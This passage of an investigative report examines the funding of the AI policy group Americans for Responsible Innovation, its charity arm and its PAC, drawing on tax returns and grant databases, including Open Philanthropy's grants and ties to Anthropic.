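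Over the same three weeks, the PAC gave away $20,000. Seven gifts went to committees supporting Republicans and four to committees supporting Democrats, mostly $1,000 each. The Republicans included John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, and the Democrats included Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The largest gift, $5,000, went to another political committee, ALSOPAC.

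The PAC's reported operating costs of $2,277 were low for a committee that had raised more than $160,000. ARI probably covers most of the administration, since its team page lists a PAC assistant. Election law allows an organisation to pay such costs for a PAC it sponsors, and the PAC doesn't have to report them as contributions, so the true cost of running ARI PAC could be much higher.

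## Backers: what the returns withhold and other records show

ARI's largest known backer is Coefficient Giving, which was still called Open Philanthropy when it recommended a $3 million grant to ARI. That grant probably made up about 57% of ARI's revenue in 2024. ARI names other donors too, but the available records don't show how much any of them gave. About $2.2 million of that year's gifts therefore can't be matched to particular donors.

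### The supporters ARI names

The public copies of the tax returns omit donors' names, but Americans for Responsible Innovation lists some of its supporters on its website, without amounts or dates.

| Supporter | Who they are |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | A grantmaker whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna |
| Omidyar Network | The philanthropic organisation of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay |
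| Inclusive Abundance Action | Apparently the advocacy arm of the Inclusive Abundance Initiative, a Connecticut nonprofit that supports policy research |
| Brad Carson and Julie Carson | ARI's president and his wife |
| Eric Gastfriend and Caroline Mehl | ARI's executive director and, apparently, the co-founder of the Constructive Dialogue Institute, an education nonprofit |
| Steve Newman | Probably the software engineer who helped create the program that became Google Docs and now writes about AI |

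ARI introduces these names with the word "including", so it may have other donors. The list doesn't show who gave in 2024, or whether any of the money went to CRI instead.

ARI also says it has a recommendation from Founders Pledge, a charity whose members, mostly entrepreneurs, promise to give away part of what they earn from selling their companies. The recommendation may lead those members to donate to ARI, but it isn't itself a donation.

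ARI refuses money from for-profit corporations and non-US entities, which would rule out a gift from Anthropic or Google. Under this policy, it could still accept gifts from people who work for AI companies or own shares in them, or from a nonprofit that accepts corporate money. ARI doesn't say whether CRI follows the same policy.

### Open Philanthropy's two grants

Some donors missing from Americans for Responsible Innovation's tax returns disclose their gifts in their own returns, because a tax-exempt group generally has to name each US organisation to which it gives more than $5,000 in a year. Individuals and companies do not publish such lists.

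In August 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to ARI of $3 million over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a grant to CRI of the same amount over the same period. Both grants came under Open Philanthropy's work on risks from advanced AI and were for general support, which lets the recipient decide how to spend the money.

Open Philanthropy "recommends" grants because separate legal entities pay them. ARI's came from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) in California. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, an entry in a fundraising database, lists a $2,948,728 grant from the fund to ARI. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a similar entry, places it on the fund's 2024 return. It was the second largest of the 29 grants listed for that year.

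The $2,948,728 and the $3 million are almost certainly the same grant. The fund seems to discount a multi-year grant slightly when it first records it and add the difference the next year. Kindora lists $2,977,361 for California YIMBY, a housing group, in one year and $22,639 in the next, which add up to exactly $3 million. The two entries for Open New York, another housing group, add up to exactly $2 million.

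ARI's figure is $51,272 short of $3 million. A second payment of $1.5 million, due a year later and discounted at about 3.5%, would explain the gap. If so, the fund's 2025 return should list another $51,272 for ARI.

Impala correctly puts the Action Fund's grant to ARI at $2.9 million, but its summary of ARI on the same page gives $16.8 million, which is the total of all 29 grants.

CRI had probably received half its Open Philanthropy grant by the end of 2024, since its unpaid pledges matched the other half. ARI's $3.1 million in unpaid pledges was more than its whole grant from Open Philanthropy, so other donors must have pledged at least $100,000 of it. If Open Philanthropy had already paid half of ARI's grant too, other donors owed ARI $1.6 million.

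The Action Fund's 2024 list doesn't include CRI. The most likely source of CRI's grant is Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's private foundation, which funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

Neither database lists a later grant to ARI, but the latest Action Fund return they cover is for 2024. The two-year grant would have run until about August 2026. If the fund renewed it that year, the renewal would appear on a return that isn't due until 2027.

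### The people behind the Action Fund

ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists Moskovitz and Tuna among the fund's directors in 2024, along with Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky. The fund received $79.3 million in contributions that year, 95% of its revenue. Its public return also omits donors' names, so it doesn't show how much came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

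Two of the directors have ties to Anthropic. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), published before ARI's public launch, reported that Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021 and that Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

Moskovitz told Politico that he would put any returns from the investment back into his philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, called it "misguided" to think that financial interests motivated the organisation, its funders or its grantees.

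### Supporters whose gifts have no recorded amount

Omidyar Network makes many of its grants through a foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund. Kindora's *Omidyar Network Fund* shows only recent grants of $250,000 or more, none of them to ARI or CRI. But the foundation's median grant is $100,000, so a typical gift would be too small to appear. Omidyar Network also has a company that can make gifts without publishing a list of them.

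The network's approach to AI differs from Open Philanthropy's. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that the network was putting up $30 million to bring more diverse voices into AI development and governance while promoting competition. Open Philanthropy's AI funding has concentrated on catastrophic risks from future systems.

Inclusive Abundance Action's gift may have been fairly small. Grantable's *Inclusive Abundance Initiative Inc* shows that its apparent sister group, the Inclusive Abundance Initiative, made seven grants totaling $260,000 in 2024. But Inclusive Abundance Action could have a much larger budget, and no list of its grants turned up. The Initiative has received only $10,000 from Open Philanthropy, for a conference, according to Open Philanthropy's *Inclusive Abundance Initiative Abundance Conference*. That is far too little to suggest that Open Philanthropy was using the group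 to fund ARI indirectly.

Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* lists CRI without giving an amount or a date. It praises CRI's policy research, coalition-building and educational work for Congress. ARI's website mentions only a recommendation from Founders Pledge, so any money may all have gone to CRI.

Kindora's *Founders Pledge Inc* lists grants of $88,000 or more from the charity's US arm, none of them to CRI. CRI's grant may have been smaller, or it may have come in another year or from another part of Founders Pledge, which also operates in Britain.

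### CRI's three large donors

CRI's return gives some indication of how many large donors it had. A charity that claims broad public support must identify donors who gave more than 2% of its total support, then add up the amounts above that threshold. CRI's total support was $4,631,047, so the threshold was $92,621. A donor who gave $500,000 would have exceeded it by $407,379.

CRI reported that its large donors exceeded the threshold by $3,422,137 in all, according to Siviq's copy of the return. Their full gifts equal that amount plus $92,621 for each donor. The public copy doesn't give the number of donors, but only one number produces a round total:

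| Assumed number of large donors | Total of their gifts |
|---|---|
| 1 | $3,514,758 |
| 2 | $3,607,379 |
| 3 | $3,700,000 |
| 4 | $3,792,621 |
| 5 | $3,885,242 |

Donors usually make large gifts in round sums, so three donors is by far the best fit. The arithmetic alone allows up to 12, since 13 would have given more than CRI raised. The number three and the $3.7 million are inferences, not figures CRI reported, and they would be wrong if one donor had given an uneven amount, such as a block of shares.

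CRI may have had other large donors that this calculation misses. The form leaves out gifts from government bodies and publicly supported charities, including gifts from many donor-advised funds (accounts at a charity that wealthy people use for their giving). It also counts a married couple as one donor.

Open Philanthropy's funder was probably one of the three large donors. CRI raised $4,625,300 in gifts, of which those three gave $3.7 million. The remaining $925,300 is too small to include a $3 million grant. If CRI counted the whole grant in 2024, the other two large donors gave $700,000 together.

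CRI could eventually lose its public charity status because it relies on so few donors. Only $1,203,163 of its support, or 26%, counted as public. The usual minimum is one-third, measured over five years, but new charities are exempt for their first five years. From 2029 CRI will have to meet the one-third test or a more flexible one with a 10% minimum. If it fails both, the IRS could treat it as a private foundation, subject to stricter rules and a near-total ban on lobbying.

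### Open Philanthropy's share of 2024 revenue

Open Philanthropy's share depends on how much of each two-year grant the groups counted as 2024 revenue. If the second half had conditions attached, they would have counted only $1.5 million each.

| Share of 2024 revenue | ARI | CRI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| If each counted half its grant | 29% | 32% | 30% |
| If each counted its whole grant | 57% | 65% | 61% |

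The higher estimates are much more likely. The Action Fund recorded nearly all of ARI's grant in 2024, and CRI's $1.5 million in unpaid pledges matches the second half of its grant. If ARI recorded the same discounted amount as the fund, its share would be 56%. The estimates assume that Open Philanthropy made no other grants to the two groups that year.

Counting two years of support at once may overstate ARI's dependence on Open Philanthropy. Spreading the grant evenly over two years, and leaving the second half out of 2024 revenue, reduces Open Philanthropy's share to 40%. But other donors may also have promised money for more than one year, and spreading out their gifts would raise the share again.

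Open Philanthropy's share of the money ARI received in 2024 is harder to estimate. ARI received $2,144,469 that year, excluding unpaid pledges. Open Philanthropy may have provided none of it, if it had not yet paid any of its grant, or $1.5 million (70%), if it had paid half.

By Siviq's figure for ARI's contributions, donors other than its largest backer gave or pledged about $2,236,000 in 2024, equal to 86% of what ARI spent that year. This support could have come from a handful of people or from hundreds.

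### The dispute over donors

Critics of AI safety groups in Washington say the groups speak for a small circle of wealthy donors, some with ties to Anthropic. These critics consider the label "public interest" misleading and say the rules the groups support could help Anthropic by burdening its smaller competitors.

The first part of this criticism has some basis in ARI's case. One grantmaker probably supplied more than half its 2024 revenue, and two of the three individual or joint entries on its donor list include its founders. But many young nonprofits start with one large grant and their founders' money. Omidyar Network's support also shows that not all of ARI's backers focus on catastrophic risk.

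The link to Anthropic is weaker. It rests on Moskovitz's investment and Karnofsky's marriage and job, and the tax returns contain no sign that the company influenced ARI. New rules for the most advanced AI models would also impose costs on Anthropic, though critics answer that a large company can absorb them more easily than a start-up can.

ARI replies that it runs independently of its donors. In explaining its principles, it says that policymakers should listen to industry without letting it dominate the debate, and that a "key motivation" for founding ARI was to offer policymakers expertise free of financial conflicts of interest.

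ARI's ban on corporate gifts supports that claim, but it doesn't cover a donor's personal investments. Moskovitz's promise to give away any returns addresses the concern that he might profit from regulation, though not the influence that comes with providing so much of a group's budget. A grantmaker can shape the debate by choosing which groups to fund, even if it never tells them what to say.

ARI's lobbying record is some evidence that it has its own agenda. For example, it worked on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which addresses a present-day harm well outside Open Philanthropy's focus on catastrophic AI risks. Grant agreements or correspondence with donors would be better evidence either way, but the public records don't include them.

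### Public First Action and Anthropic's $20 million

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, another group that Carson helped to found. Public First Action is a separate 501(c)(4) that supports AI safeguards and spends money on elections. Carson's co-founder there is Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah.

Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reports that the group had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Anthropic had given only its original $20 million by then, according to a person familiar with the matter. Public First Action has ties to three political action committees, one that backs Republicans, one that backs Democrats and one that is bipartisan.

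Carson said the donations would show elected officials that they wouldn't be alone if they supported AI safeguards. He and Stewart presented the surge as a response to spending by industry-backed groups against candidates who favor regulation.

The ARI figures above don't include Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action, because the company made it in 2026. The gift was nearly four times ARI's 2024 revenue, so confusing the two groups would greatly overstate ARI's budget. The gift didn't break ARI's ban on corporate money, which doesn't apply to Public First Action.

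Carson is president of ARI, which refuses corporate money, and co-founded Public First Action, which accepted $20 million from Anthropic. People who worry about Anthropic's influence can reasonably ask how separate the two groups are in practice. ARI's policy wouldn't clearly prevent it from accepting a grant from Public First Action, which is a US nonprofit. Any such grant over $5,000 should appear, with ARI's name, on Public First Action's tax return.
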